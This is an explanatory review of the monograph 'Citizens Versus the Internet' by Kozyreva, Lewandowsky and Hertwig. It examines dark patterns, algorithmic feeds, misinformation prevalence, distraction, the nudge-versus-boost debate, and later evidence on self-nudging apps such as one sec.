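# "Citizens Versus the Internet": Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig on cognitive tools for digital environments

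## What the monograph says is wrong with online environments

*Citizens Versus the Internet*, by Anastasia Kozyreva, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig, is a monograph on how the internet affects people's judgment and self-control, and what psychology can offer in response. It was published in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* on 16 December 2020. Kozyreva and Hertwig worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and Lewandowsky at the universities of Bristol and Western Australia. They set out to review the interventions that psychological research supports, especially "boosts", which build people's own competences instead of steering their behaviour. They argue that manipulative design, the software that selects content, false information and constant distraction wear down people's control over what they see, believe and attend to.

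"Citizens Versus the Internet" compares online environments with life offline. Someone has designed every online environment, and a company can change a website's default setting in less than a day, while a city may need years to become friendly to cyclists. People online also have less information for judging what they read. They often cannot tell who wrote something or how reliable the writer is, and they can mistake a scattered fringe for a large group because its members find one another so easily.

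### Design that steers

A choice architecture is the designed setting, such as a cafeteria or a social media feed, in which people choose. It includes the order of the options, the layout, and the default that applies to anyone who does nothing. Most online choice architectures are designed by companies that make their money from advertising. The longer users stay, the more advertisements they see and the more data these companies collect about their behaviour. Kozyreva and colleagues use Facebook as their example. Its notifications are red because red suggests urgency, its "like" button gives users quick approval, and its feed has no end where they might stop reading.

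Whether such features are objectionable depends on how they work. Persuasion tries to convince people and leaves them their options. Coercion removes every option but one, as when a service makes users accept its privacy terms or delete their accounts. Manipulation also leaves people their options, but it steers them towards the manipulator's ends by covertly exploiting a weakness, such as inattention, rather than by convincing them. The red badge is a borderline case of manipulation because everyone can see it, but few people think about why it is red.

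Dark patterns are easier to classify. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term for interfaces that steer, pressure or deceive users into decisions they did not intend. One of them, the "roach motel", is named after a cockroach trap because it is easy to get into and hard to get out of. When the monograph appeared, opening an Amazon account took a few clicks, but closing one required finding a hidden option and then writing to customer service. Another, "forced continuity", turns a free trial into a paid subscription without warning.

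Mathur and colleagues, whose survey the monograph cites, ran automated detection tools over 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, or roughly one site in nine. Some sites slipped extra items into the basket. Others created a sense of scarcity or urgency, as hotel-booking sites and airlines often do. These figures don't show how many shoppers bought something they did not want.

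Hidden defaults work because most people never go several clicks deep into a settings menu, so whatever the company has preselected stays in force, including settings that share a user's location. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires privacy-friendly defaults, yet a study of the consent tools on British websites found that only 11.8% met the law's minimal requirements of explicit consent, no pre-ticked boxes, and a refusal as easy as an acceptance. Kozyreva and colleagues use this to reinterpret the "privacy paradox", the finding that people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. The reason may be less that people are lazy than that companies have made the protective option hard to choose.

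### Algorithmic curation

Search engines, recommender systems and news feeds all depend on algorithmic curation, the selection and ranking of content by software. The monograph calls this "AI-assisted information architectures". Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig accept that the internet would be unusable without it. For example, someone in Sydney who searches for "Newcastle" probably wants the Australian city, not the British one. But they object that users lose control. Companies treat their ranking rules as trade secrets, and even engineers struggle to reconstruct how a machine-learning system reached a given ordering. Users therefore hand decisions to a process that neither they nor the public can inspect, and when the outcome is bad, it is unclear who is responsible.

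YouTube is the monograph's main example. Its recommender was designed mainly to increase watching time, and journalists reported that it led viewers from videos of Donald Trump to white supremacists, and from videos of Bernie Sanders to left-wing conspiracy theories. Later evidence suggests this path is rare. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) report that fewer than 10% of YouTube viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in autumn 2020, and that 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of the exposure in the second half of that year. YouTube had by then promised to recommend fewer conspiracy videos, which might explain the low numbers. But extremist viewing was also low in 2016–2019, when far-left and far-right sources together made up less than 0.5% of watching time. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review,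 said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

The evidence on ranking comes from the laboratory. When Epstein and Robertson gave undecided voters a simulated search engine whose results favoured one candidate, preferences shifted by 20% or more. Kozyreva and colleagues compare this shift with the margin of victory in American presidential elections, which was below 4% in four of the previous five. The effect has held up in later studies. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a 2024 replication, lists a series of full and partial replications since 2015. It also describes an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 participants, in which the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted further, on average, than those who did not, so awareness alone may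 be poor protection. The comparison with election margins is looser, because undecided voters are only part of an electorate and a simulation of slanted rankings does not establish that any real search engine slants its results.

Profiling raises a related worry. From 300 of a person's Facebook likes, an algorithm can predict their personality more accurately than their spouse can. Campaigns can then microtarget people, sending each group messages that nobody else sees. According to a former employee, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica aimed fear-based messages at neurotic people during Trump's 2016 campaign. There is much better evidence that algorithms can predict personality than that microtargeted messages change votes.

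The best-known criticism of curation is that it confines people to echo chambers and filter bubbles. An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear only from the like-minded, and a filter bubble is one that an algorithm creates by selecting content to match a person's past behaviour. The monograph reports that researchers disagree about this criticism. Some find news audiences less fragmented than people assume, others find face-to-face contact more segregated than online talk, and a study of Facebook found that users' own choices narrowed what they saw more than the algorithm did. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig argue that the two influences are hard to separate, because a recommender learns from what people pick and then gives them more of it.

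At the time, little experimental evidence from live feeds was available to settle the matter. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the curated feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue that this result does not show that algorithms are harmless, because switching off a curated feed leaves in place any accounts it has already led people to follow.

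In the summer of 2023, researchers paid active American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those who were used to it. Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

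The content of the feeds suggests why. X's algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then reach them under either setting. One weakness is that the users who started on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, had chosen it and may differ from the rest in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure. Reweighting the sample by age, education and other known traits did not remove the asymmetry. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

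Other researchers have changed how feeds are ranked. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without intervention, the extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds for a week. Users who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more became 2.48 degrees cooler. Both estimates are uncertain (the confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06), but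 we would expect these opposite effects if the posts were responsible. The changes also affected users' anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but these effects had faded by the final survey.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants. Some moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, one also moved toxic posts down, and one inserted news from credible outlets. Pooled, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between feelings for the two parties, which is part of that index, narrowed by about 1.5 points. News knowledge, well-being and support for partisan violence did not change. The extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones,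 so the rankings might have a larger effect if the companies applied them.

These results support the monograph's concern about ranking, but the effects are small. Ranking shifts political attitudes by a point or two on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the direction depends on what the ranking favours. There is less evidence that users are sealed in bubbles, and Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little sign of this. Their own finding about followed accounts, though, is close to what the monograph proposed. Users choose to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, and they keep following those accounts after the algorithm stops promoting them.

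### False and misleading information

Kozyreva and colleagues call false or misleading content misinformation when the intent behind it is unknown or irrelevant, and disinformation when someone spreads it with malicious intent. They attribute its success partly to how online media work and partly to how people think. Anyone can publish without an editor, and one message can reach millions of people. False stories on Twitter (now X) spread faster and further than true ones; they were more novel, and the ones that went viral tended to provoke fear, disgust and surprise. People who do not stop to think are more likely to believe such stories. Sharing is partly separate from belief, and depends more on whether a headline suits a person's politics than on whether it is true.

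The monograph tabulates five studies, all using American data, of how much fake news people encounter, and their figures are low. In one, which counted television as well as online media, fake news made up 0.15% of the daily media diet. In another, 1% of the registered voters sampled on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposures to fake-news sources. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig argue that such figures are a lower bound, because the researchers counted only visits to, or shares from, fixed lists of between 21 and a few hundred disreputable websites. This left out false advertisements, untrue statements by politicians and misleading reports in mainstream outlets. Counting clicks also misses everyone who reads a headline and scrolls on, and Facebook users open only about 7% of the news links in their feeds.

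Budak and colleagues looked at much of the same evidence four years later, with the opposite emphasis. They argue that public debate exaggerates average exposure, how much algorithms contribute to it, and how much social media contributes to wider problems such as polarization. Much of the exaggeration comes from citing counts without the totals they belong to. The press widely repeated that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

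Some of the monograph's evidence is open to this criticism. It reports that the 20 top false election stories of 2016 drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, against 7.4 million for the 20 top stories from legitimate news sites. These figures measure engagement, which is public and comes disproportionately from a minority of users, and Budak and colleagues warn against treating them as counts of what people saw. The monograph also cites surveys in which large majorities say they come across made-up news. But Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, which suggests that such impressions are a poor measure of what people actually see. The "lower bound" also needs a qualification. Estimates based on lists of websites miss falsehoods that appear elsewhere, as the monograph says, but they also count every accurate article on a disreputable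 site as false, so they can be too low or too high.

Lewandowsky joined Ecker, Tay and other colleagues in a reply, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024). They argued that misinformation is far from negligible under a reasonably broad definition, and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. Much of the disagreement about prevalence is therefore about what to count as misinformation. People rarely read fabricated articles from hoax sites, but they more often encounter misleading campaign advertisements and politicians' false claims on the evening news, which the 0.15% figure did not measure.

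It is harder to establish what misinformation causes. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore misinformation and that it shapes the particular form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they doubt that it makes people refuse vaccines. In their view, people who already distrust institutions go looking for such claims, so the distrust is what needs explaining. The monograph's most serious cases do not easily fit the idea that misinformation is a harmless symptom. False rumours about child kidnappers, passed around Indian WhatsApp groups in 2018, incited mobs that killed 29 people. Still, such cases don't show how much misinformation changes the average citizen's mind, and the low exposure figures are some evidence on that question. Those figures also matter for any remedy aimed at the general public, because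 the heaviest consumers of false content are few and many of them seek it out.

### Distraction

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". As a measure of how the competition for attention has sped up, Kozyreva and colleagues cite the time a Twitter hashtag stayed popular, which fell from an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. This competition also interrupts people. Phone notifications impair performance on demanding tasks even when people do not pick up the phone, and in studies of school and university students, the typical student could not go more than three to five minutes without checking messages or browsing.

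To explain why people keep checking, the authors turn to the experiments in which B. F. Skinner trained rats and pigeons with food. What mattered was the reward and also its schedule, of which there are four basic types:

- On a fixed-ratio schedule the reward comes after a set number of actions.
- On a fixed-interval schedule it becomes available at predictable times.
- On a variable-ratio schedule it comes after a number of actions that varies around an average, as with a slot machine.
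- On a variable-interval schedule it becomes available at unpredictable times, as text messages do.

Both variable schedules produce steady responding, and the variable-ratio schedule produces the highest rate. Users keep checking their inboxes because a new message could arrive at any moment, even if there was none a minute ago. If the post came once a day at ten, people would have no reason to look at nine. Likes, matches and comments arrive just as irregularly as messages.

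It is less certain that companies set out to exploit this. A co-founder of the dating app Tinder has acknowledged that behaviourist research inspired its algorithms, but the monograph says only that internet companies "may be" using such schedules. Likes would arrive irregularly even if companies didn't plan it, because other people send them when they please. In an analysis of four large social-media datasets, the timing of people's posts fitted models of reward learning first developed for animals. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig call this evidence initial and suggestive. It concerns how often people post rather than the compulsive checking they want to explain.

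Feed experiments bear on the monograph's broader assumption that companies tune their feeds to keep people using them. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's feed algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which is roughly what this assumption implies. But the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, which were not designed to maximise engagement, cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X.

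## Boosts, nudges and the case for equipping citizens

Kozyreva and colleagues sort the remedies that psychology can offer into nudges, technocognition and boosts.

### Three kinds of intervention

A nudge is a change in the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, unlike banning junk food. The best-documented nudge is the default, an option selected in advance, which shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations in a meta-analysis cited in the monograph, a medium-sized effect. The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, cite another meta-analysis that found no evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency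 of journals to favour successful studies.

Technocognition means changing technology on the basis of cognitive science, often by adding friction, a small obstacle that slows people down. After mob killings in India, WhatsApp limited forwarding a message to five chats. Such a limit gives people time to cool off, and a label that marks a message as forwarded helps recipients see that it did not originate with the friend who sent it. But authoritarian governments also use friction to keep citizens away from information.

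A boost improves a person's competence to decide in line with their own goals, and works only with their cooperation. The monograph's example is teaching people to always ask for the absolute numbers when they read health news, a rule they can then apply to any drug. If a drug cuts strokes from 28 to 15 per 1,000 people, the absolute reduction is 1.3 percentage points, which sounds much less impressive than "reduces the chance of stroke by 48%". (The relative reduction is 46%; the monograph's 48% is a slip.)

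| | What it targets | Must the person cooperate? | What remains after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Behaviour | No, and people may not notice it | Nothing; behaviour reverts |
| Technocognition | Behaviour | Only to get past the obstacle | Probably little |
| Boost | Competence | Yes, and people can refuse | The competence, if the boost is a long-term one |

The rows for nudges and boosts follow Herzog and Hertwig, who adapted their comparison from Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017). The last entry for technocognition is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a forwarding limit is unlikely to restrain anyone after the company lifts it.

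Boosts can be short-term or long-term. Suppose that 10% of the patients who walk into a clinic have sepsis, and that certain symptoms appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. How likely is a patient with the symptoms to have sepsis? The answer is easier to see with counts of people than with percentages. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis and 8 of them show the symptoms, while 90 do not have it and 9 of them show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47%. A health authority that prints its figures this way gives readers a short-term boost, which helps them with that one question. Teaching people to convert percentages into counts themselves is a long-term boost.

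### Cases that are hard to classify

The table compares long-term boosts with nudges that steer people without informing them. It leaves out short-term boosts and "educative nudges", which work through reminders, warnings and information. Many of the measures platforms have tried against misinformation belong to these omitted categories.

The monograph's glossary lists fact-check labels under educative nudges and pop-ups with information about a source under boosts, although both put information on the screen that readers can ignore. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that people who see such information repeatedly might develop a lasting competence, in which case the same label would be a nudge for some readers and a boost for others.

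Accuracy reminders prompt people to think about whether a headline is true before they share it. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig cite experiments in which these reminders reduced people's intention to share false headlines, and they write that technocognition and educative nudges "converge" here. By the table's criteria, a reminder is closer to a nudge, because it targets sharing and teaches people no new skill.

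The Norwegian broadcaster NRK made readers pass a short quiz about an article before they could comment on it. Anyone who passed could write what they liked, but trolls were unlikely to make the effort. Kozyreva and colleagues class the quiz as technocognition and say it is not a nudge, because it blocks commenting until the reader answers correctly. Like a boost, it requires the reader's cooperation, but its purpose is to improve the discussion, and it does not teach readers a skill they can use on other sites.

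In a commentary published alongside Kozyreva and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Lisa Fazio suggested that the three categories may have no clear boundaries and that boosts may simply be a form of education. If so, what psychologists know about teaching applies to boosts, such as the finding that people learn better when they spread out their practice. Herzog and Hertwig say that boosts focus more on knowing how to do something, such as checking a source, than on knowing facts, though plenty of ordinary teaching does too. Fazio's point seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for boosts, which depends more on whether people keep and use the skills than on whether boosts are distinct from education.

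### The argument for boosts

"Citizens Versus the Internet" supports boosts with five claims. Companies outmatch public-spirited designers, fixes built into an interface do not last, and regulation lags behind technology. People can also learn simple strategies with little effort, and boosts respect their autonomy.

Governments can't rearrange Facebook the way they can rearrange the food in their own canteens. Companies know the same techniques as public nudgers, such as setting defaults and ordering options, and they have more data, more money and control of the screen. Herzog and Hertwig make a similar point about food, noting that people consume most ultra-processed calories at home or in shops and restaurants, where public nudgers have little reach. These limits are a good reason not to rely on nudges but a weaker reason to rely on boosts, because a company that can outmatch a government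 department can also outmatch an individual user.

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists, object to the focus on individuals. They distinguish interventions that target individuals from those that change the system in which individuals act. In their view, the first kind has modest effects and crowds out the second, because politicians and business leaders would rather hold individuals responsible than change the system. For example, the fossil fuel lobby promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and credit card companies pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools.

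Herzog and Hertwig accept that industry can misuse boosts in this way, and they want systemic reform as well. They describe competent citizens as a first line of response and argue that boosts can make other policies work better, since people who understand saving are more likely to take up an incentive to save. But even if boosts help other policies work, offering them might weaken support for regulation. The monograph warns that a green-energy default might reduce support for a carbon tax. A cheap course in spotting manipulation could similarly reduce support for regulating platforms.

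Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *Moving from nudging to boosting*, make much the same complaint about nudges, which they argue let governments avoid confronting corporate interests. The philosopher Luc Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, applies it to boosts. Hertwig recommends longer family mealtimes as one boost, and in a trial they led children to eat more fruit and vegetables. Bovens thinks policymakers might do better to look at poor districts where fresh food is hard to buy, and at parents whose poverty leaves them no energy to cook.

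Kozyreva and colleagues argue that anything built into an interface can disappear overnight. They point out that adding a "retweet" button, a seemingly trivial change, allowed a small number of people, or even bots, to set off global cascades of information. They expect general competences to survive such changes better than a fix to any one interface would. But competences can go out of date too. For example, people who have learnt to trust addresses ending in ".org" rely on a cue that does not show whether a site is trustworthy. Kozyreva and colleagues also concede that inoculation is ineffective against unexpected or novel forms of deception.

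Herzog and Hertwig report that very few studies have examined the long-term effects of boosts, and that few have demonstrated effects outside the laboratory. The lack of long-term evidence is a serious gap because durability is supposed to be the main practical advantage of boosts over nudges.

Kozyreva and colleagues wrote that the digital transformation was happening in "what is largely a regulatory vacuum", citing Facebook's decision to allow false statements in political advertisements. That was already an overstatement for Europe, where the GDPR had applied since 2018, and it is now out of date there. The EU's Digital Services Act has covered the largest platforms since 2023 and most others since February 2024. It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to society and offer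 a version of their recommendations without profiling.

The European Commission has begun to enforce the act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the company's paid blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications also broke the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied mostly on older consumer law. A court struck down the FTC's broader rule on easy cancellation in July 2025. That September, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict addictive feeds for minors.

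There is no longer a regulatory vacuum, but the claim that regulation lags behind technology still looks sound. The fine against X came five years after the monograph, and the Digital Services Act does not make false political advertisements illegal. Boosts have the same problem, because Kozyreva and colleagues want platforms and regulators to help deliver the tools to the public, and getting a new subject into schools takes years.

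An old dispute in psychology bears on whether people can learn simple strategies with little effort. The research behind nudging, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, catalogued systematic errors in people's judgment. Hertwig belongs to a rival tradition, which holds that simple rules of thumb often work well when they suit the situation. Herzog and Hertwig trace part of the disagreement to how the experiments were designed. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers often let participants practise with feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. The later studies of bias mostly used written scenarios that gave participants no chance to learn. This is some reason to think training can work. But a social media feed is closer to the later experiments, since few people find out afterwards which headlines they scrolled past were false.

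People also differ in their ability and motivation to learn. Herzog and Hertwig call it a "serious risk" that boosts will discriminate against less educated or more disadvantaged people. They reply that nudges are unequal too. Opting out of a default takes thought and effort, so people with less education or motivation may be more likely to stay with whatever the designer chose. That is true, but unlike a boost, a good default protects people who do nothing. Kozyreva and colleagues expect the tools to benefit only some users. Many of the heaviest consumers of false content seek it out, and they may be the least interested in learning to avoid it.

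The last claim, about autonomy, holds because nobody can receive a boost without knowing it, and anyone can refuse. Many people seem to value this kind of openness. In an American survey of 430 people cited in the monograph, 55% to 74% preferred nudges that inform to nudges that work automatically, though the researchers had not told them which kind was more effective.

Bovens doubts that this makes boosts morally superior, citing breast cancer screening. An infographic by Mike Pearson shows that four of 200 women die of breast cancer without screening and three die with it, but that three other screened women are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the infographic, although its leaflet gives these figures in words. If a clearer presentation led more women to refuse screening, more might die. Bovens concludes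 that health officials might reasonably do a little less to improve women's understanding if that would save lives.

In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) answer that the infographic omits false alarms, which women also need to know about. This hardly helps their case, because it gives women one more reason to stay away. Their better argument is that women weigh these harms differently, so neither officials nor a medical industry with its own interests should choose for them.

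Bovens also argues that if people may nudge themselves, they may also authorise an elected government to nudge them, provided that the nudges are transparent and easy to resist. In his view, a policy is not morally better because it counts as a "boost". Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, had already called the contrast "a distinction without a normative difference". Hertwig and colleagues defend the labels as a guide for policymakers, and add that their case for boosting is not an argument against seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes. The two sides are closer on internet policy than this exchange suggests, because Kozyreva and colleagues support laws that require privacy-friendly defaults, and a democratically chosen default is the kind of nudge that Bovens defends.

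### Matching tools to problems

"Citizens Versus the Internet" concludes, fairly cautiously, that boosts should "at the very least" complement regulation or nudges. For example, the law should still protect people who never change their privacy settings.

"Citizens Versus the Internet" matches different boosts to different problems. Against manipulative design and distraction, Kozyreva and colleagues recommend self-nudging, which means redesigning one's own surroundings, and deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use some information. They reason that people should reduce their exposure to attempts at influence because nobody can notice and resist them all. Against false information and targeted political advertising, they recommend simple decision aids and inoculation, which help people judge what they see. Experiments had already tested some of these tools, while support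 for others came from related research on subjects such as self-control.

The monograph turns the map into four rules for users, each with a counterpart for policymakers:

- Organise your digital environment to suit your goals. Policymakers should make sure that users have enough control to do this.
- Learn to ignore misleading and inessential information. Policymakers could require clear signs of how reliable content is.
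- Make a habit of simple rules for protecting your data and judging information. Policymakers should develop these rules with researchers and give them to users.
- Immunise yourself against the most common kinds of manipulation. Policymakers should monitor these and provide inoculations in time.

In 2024 Kozyreva, Lewandowsky, Hertwig and 27 other researchers published a "toolbox" of interventions in *Nature Human Behaviour*, based on 81 scientific papers. Unlike the earlier map, it deals only with misinformation and leaves out distraction and manipulative design, but it covers a broader range of interventions, extending well beyond boosts. According to The Communication Initiative's *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*, a summary of the paper, the toolbox contains nine types of intervention in three categories. Nudges target behaviour, "boosts and educational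 interventions" target competences, and refutation strategies, such as debunking a false claim, target beliefs.

The toolbox described in The Decision Lab's *The Misinformation Mitigation Toolbox* no longer has technocognition as a category. Its diagram puts friction among the nudges, together with accuracy prompts and messages about social norms. Lateral reading, which means judging a source by checking what others say about it, appears among the boosts with media-literacy tips. The three categories overlap, so an intervention may belong to more than one. Boosts now share a category with education, as Fazio, one of the paper's authors, had suggested.

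The toolbox does not rank the nine types by effectiveness, and differences between the studies make the types hard to compare. The Communication Initiative notes that few of the studies tested long-term effects, and that evidence from the Global North is overrepresented for many types. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024) explains that lateral reading and media-literacy tips build skills people can use on their own, while debunking, accuracy prompts and fact-checking labels depend on experts, policymakers or platforms.

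The monograph called boosts "potentially the most resilient" measures in the face of rapid technological change. The 2024 paper also seems to shift the emphasis to changes to the system, such as platform design, content moderation and regulation, which it says "may be particularly effective and long-lasting".

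## Self-nudging and deliberate ignorance

Self-nudging means redesigning one's surroundings, such as notifications and default settings, to steer one's own behaviour. Someone who eats too many biscuits can move them to the back of a high cupboard, and someone who opens Instagram too often can take it off their phone. In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) propose that governments explain to people how nudges work, so that people can use them at home.

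### Nudges, willpower and commitment devices

A self-nudge differs from an ordinary nudge in who makes the change and what they know about it. Reijula and Hertwig reviewed 14 studies in which researchers rearranged food to improve people's diets. The researchers did not tell participants in any of them what they had changed or why it should work. A self-nudger has to know both. Self-nudgers also choose their own goals, so nobody has to guess what they want. A person who loves sweets and accepts the extra weight, for example, has no problem to fix.

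Self-nudgers act before a temptation is in front of them, so they rely less on willpower to resist it. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people who want to eat few peanuts should never eat the first one, because its taste makes the next harder to refuse. Following that rule still takes willpower at the table, much more than moving the bowl to another room does.

A commitment device locks people into a plan or penalizes them for abandoning it. Dieters might promise to give money to a political campaign they detest if they miss their target weight. A self-nudge usually leaves the option open and only makes it less convenient. Reijula and Hertwig consider rigid self-binding impractical for digital technology, because most people need it for work. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because their examples of self-nudges include public promises enforced by a "commitment referee",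 and they let self-nudgers remove options altogether, which a nudge by definition cannot do.

### Three ways to nudge oneself online

Kozyreva and colleagues describe three forms of self-nudging. One is to make distractions harder to reach. People can turn off notifications that do not come from another person, or allow them only from the apps they use with friends and family. They can keep maps and calendars on the phone's front screen and hide games and social media in folders, or use social media only on a computer at home. They can also put the phone out of sight, since merely having it in view appears to impair attention and memory slightly, although the effect does not show up in every experiment.

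Another self-nudge is to change default settings, including those for privacy and personalised advertising. Reijula and Hertwig also suggest changing the browser's home page from a social media site to a good news site.

The remaining form uses software. Apps such as Freedom and Cold Turkey block distracting sites or limit the time people spend on them, and a browser add-on can show readers whether their news reading is as balanced as they intended.

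If a phone delivers messages only at nine, one and six, a check at eleven finds nothing. The variable-interval schedule of rewards that keeps people checking becomes a fixed-interval one, which produces the lowest rate of responding. This requires the phone to hold back the messages themselves. If it only silences the alerts, someone who opens the app at eleven may still find something new, so the rewards remain unpredictable. Field experiments suggest that receiving notifications in batches can improve self-reported attention, but they do not establish that the change of schedule is the reason.

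### The one sec study

When Reijula and Hertwig proposed self-nudging, they presented their examples as untested illustrations. The best-known test is Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen's *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). Users of one sec choose the apps they want to open less often. Whenever they try to open one, a pop-up shows a message asking them to reconsider, makes them wait briefly, and lets them back out.

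The researchers followed 280 users for six weeks and surveyed them before and after. On average, users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a target app. They also tried less often over time, making 37% fewer attempts by the end than in the first week. Grüning and colleagues report that these two changes together reduced actual openings of the target apps by 57%. Participants also said that they spent less time on the apps and felt more satisfied with their use.

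If a user tries to open Instagram 100 times in the first week and 63 times in the sixth, and backs out of 36% of the sixth week's attempts, they open the app about 40 times that week. That would be a fall of 60%, close to the reported 57%; the figures need not match exactly because they are averages taken over different people and weeks. This calculation treats all 100 of the first week's attempts as openings that would have happened without one sec. But the user was already backing out of some of them, and opened Instagram only about 64 times that week. Measured from those 64 openings, the fall would be about 37%.

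The field study compared users' later use with their first week, so it cannot rule out that their use would have fallen anyway. People may install such an app when their phone use is at its worst, and then return to normal. The users had also chosen to install it, presumably because they wanted to cut down. The 57% is therefore a reasonable guide to what motivated people might achieve, but a poor one to what would happen if a school put the app on every pupil's phone. Frederik Riedel, one of the study's authors, also has a stake in the result because he makes the app, as TIME reported.

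A separate online experiment tested the pop-up's three features on 500 people viewing social media clips. The option to back out had the strongest effect, and the delay also reduced viewing, but the message asking people to reconsider did not work. This fits Reijula and Hertwig's view that changing the situation is better than urging oneself to act differently.

### Does it last, and for whom?

In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed the records of 1,039 existing one sec users, who had used the app for 13.4 weeks on average. Attempts to open the target apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The share of attempts that users abandoned also fell. Over the whole period, users carried on to the target app 67% of the time.

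This second decline has two possible explanations. Some users said they now opened an app only when they had a reason to, so they had no cause to back out. Others had got used to the delay. One wrote that after a couple of months it was "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". Each explanation probably holds for some users. About 27% of the users also took at least one break of two days or more from one sec, most often starting on a Friday. They made many attempts when they came back, but the number soon dropped again. Because Haliburton and colleagues recruited through a banner inside the app, the data exclude people who had stopped using it.

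Randomised trials deal better with self-selection. In an experiment summarised by The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, researchers offered a randomly chosen group a tool for setting their own daily limits on social media apps. Nobody paid them to use it, yet 89% did, and the group's social media use fell significantly and persistently compared with the control group's. So interest in self-nudging extends beyond people who go looking for such tools.

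A smaller trial had mixed results. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) tested Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder when people exceed a limit they have set themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to use the app or not for three weeks. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (2025), a further analysis of the trial, Wellspent users spent less time on their most troublesome apps and scored lower on problematic smartphone use. But the app did not significantly improve their confidence that they could control their own behaviour (self-efficacy). The trial had 35 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, boosts are supposed to make people more competent, and the trial gives little evidence that Wellspent did so.

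Effects can also fade quickly. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025) reports an experiment with features built into the iPhone in which participants began returning to their old habits after a few days.

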